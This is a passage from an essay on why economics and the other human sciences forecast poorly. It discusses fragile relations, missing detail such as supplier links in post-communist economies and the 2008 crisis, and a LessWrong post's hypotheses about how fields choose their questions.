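Northcott gives a more careful version of the same point. He calls a relation *fragile* if nobody can predict when it will hold. An astronomer who finds a new moon can apply Newton's theory at once, because gravity works the same way everywhere. Suppose instead that a child is carrying a toy moon on a string around a toy planet. A rule such as "children keep doing what they enjoy" will predict the next orbit until the child gets bored or a friend wants a turn. Predicting the toy moon's path takes many rough rules and close observation of this particular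 child, which is how parents predict what their children will do.

Fragility is probably the best general excuse for low accuracy, because it applies even when people never hear the prediction. It also partly excuses slow improvement. What economists know about how interest rates signal a recession may stop being useful, as it seemed to in 2022, whereas meteorologists' knowledge of air pressure lasts. But researchers can still get better at recognising when a relation will hold, so fragility doesn't excuse making no progress at all.

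### Missing detail

Economists may understand what drives an economy and still lack the facts they need to forecast it. Blanchard worries about this because of two events he has studied. One was the large fall in output when Eastern European countries moved to market prices in the 1990s, which most economists didn't expect. Blanchard and Michael Kremer argued in 1997 that much of the fall came from broken links between particular firms. Under central planning, a supplier had to deliver to a given factory. After the change, it could sell to someone else or stop delivering, and the factory might have no other source.

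Even an economist with the right theory can be badly wrong about output after being slightly wrong about suppliers. Suppose that making a tractor takes ten suppliers and production stops if any of them drops out. If each has a 5% chance of dropping out, independently of the others, about 60% of tractor factories keep running. If the chance is 10%, only about 35% do. Blanchard doubts that anyone could have gathered enough information to predict the size of the fall, even with the right theory.

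Blanchard's other example is the financial crisis of 2008, when losses spread through the links between particular banks and other lenders. Economists have since learned more about such networks, and governments have made rules to limit the damage. He expects more episodes of this kind, and in March 2025 he suggested that the coming tariff wars might cause some.

This is a good excuse for missing a sudden collapse, although it is also convenient, because economists described the crucial links only after the damage. It is much weaker as an excuse for failing to improve over decades, because people can collect missing facts, as meteorologists did with satellites. Since 2008, American and European regulators have required financial firms to report far more of their dealings with one another, so economists should now be somewhat better at identifying which firms could cause others to fail.

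More data improve predictions only if they are informative about the outcome. In the Dutch study, people's stated plans predicted births better than millions of government records did.

### Choosing the questions

Perhaps people aren't especially hard to predict, and physicists only look better at prediction because they can choose what to predict. *Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, develops this idea from a paper by Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Gabe Orona Avakian. They start from the claim that people judge a field by its most impressive predictions and forget the questions it failed to answer.

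In their model, each field is a set of prediction tasks, and each task's hardness is drawn at random from the same range. The more tasks a field tries, the better its best result will be, on average. If hardness is spread evenly from 0 (perfect prediction) to 1 (no skill), the easiest of *n* tasks has an average hardness of 1/(*n* + 1). A field that tries 9 tasks can expect a best result of 0.10, and a field that tries 99 can expect 0.01. The second field looks ten times better, though the average task is equally hard in both.

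The researchers think natural scientists have more freedom to search in this way. A physicist who can't predict where each molecule of a gas will go can study its pressure and temperature instead. But if the government asks a social scientist whether a school programme will raise pupils' later earnings, the social scientist can't switch to an easier question. The researchers call this idea the Rigid Demands hypothesis.

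Their other hypothesis, Fruit in the Hand, is that evolution has already equipped us to solve the easy problems about people. If someone in a room of quiet philosophers screams and smashes a glass, everyone will look up in alarm. That prediction is more reliable than most in social science, but nobody would publish it. Removing the easiest of the 9 tasks doubles the expected best result from 0.10 to 0.20, so the field looks worse even though its subject hasn't changed.

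The post gives about even odds that the two hypotheses together explain more than 1% of the difference between fields, and at most a 1% chance that they explain more than half.

Some commenters thought even that was generous. One pointed out that people also have an instinct for physics, since anyone can guess roughly where a thrown rock will land. This is a serious problem for Fruit in the Hand, whose argument depends on people starting with a bigger advantage in psychology than in physics. Comparing the two advantages would be difficult.

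Another commenter objected that physicists did answer their original questions. They wanted to know how the planets and falling objects move, then how heat and electricity work, then what is inside the atom, and they found out. One of the researchers replied that scientists drop countless questions that nobody remembers, and listed some that physicists haven't answered. (The list includes the unexplained slowing of the Pioneer spacecraft, which physicists had in fact traced to the craft's own heat in 2012.)

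Weather forecasting is a better test of Rigid Demands, because meteorologists, like economists, can't choose their question. People want to know whether it will rain, and meteorologists have become much better at telling them. Seismologists face an equally fixed demand and still can't say when an earthquake will come. So a field with a fixed question can progress quickly or not at all, and the difference must lie mostly in the subject or the methods.

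Choice of questions can therefore explain why physics has more spectacular successes, and it partly excuses a low level of accuracy. But it can't explain why one field improves and another doesn't when each has spent decades forecasting one fixed quantity. Psychologists also have more freedom than the hypothesis suggests. Suicide researchers had a fixed question but could choose what to measure, and they mostly kept to the same few risk factors.

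Other commenters blamed the researchers. One thought that social scientists are less able than physicists, but wondered why the most able people would avoid the harder subject. The Fragile Families contest counts against this explanation, because computer scientists entered it too, and their elaborate methods hardly improved the predictions.

A more plausible suggestion in the same discussion is that a science goes wrong when the public badly wants answers and researchers have no good way to find them. In nutrition, for example, a scientist can become famous by announcing which food is healthy, whether or not anyone can know which food is. Planetary scientists also work from little evidence, but few people care enough about their answers to reward false ones. Newspapers' demand for answers about the pandemic may also explain why psychologists gave so many unsupported ones.

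Public demand for predictions does less harm where mistakes show quickly. Millions of people want to know tomorrow's weather, but a forecaster who makes it up will be found out within a day. A psychologist's claim that lockdowns will damage children for life may take decades to test, and by then few people are likely to check it. Public demand helps explain slow improvement but doesn't excuse it, because researchers could date their predictions, state them precisely and score them when the results come in.
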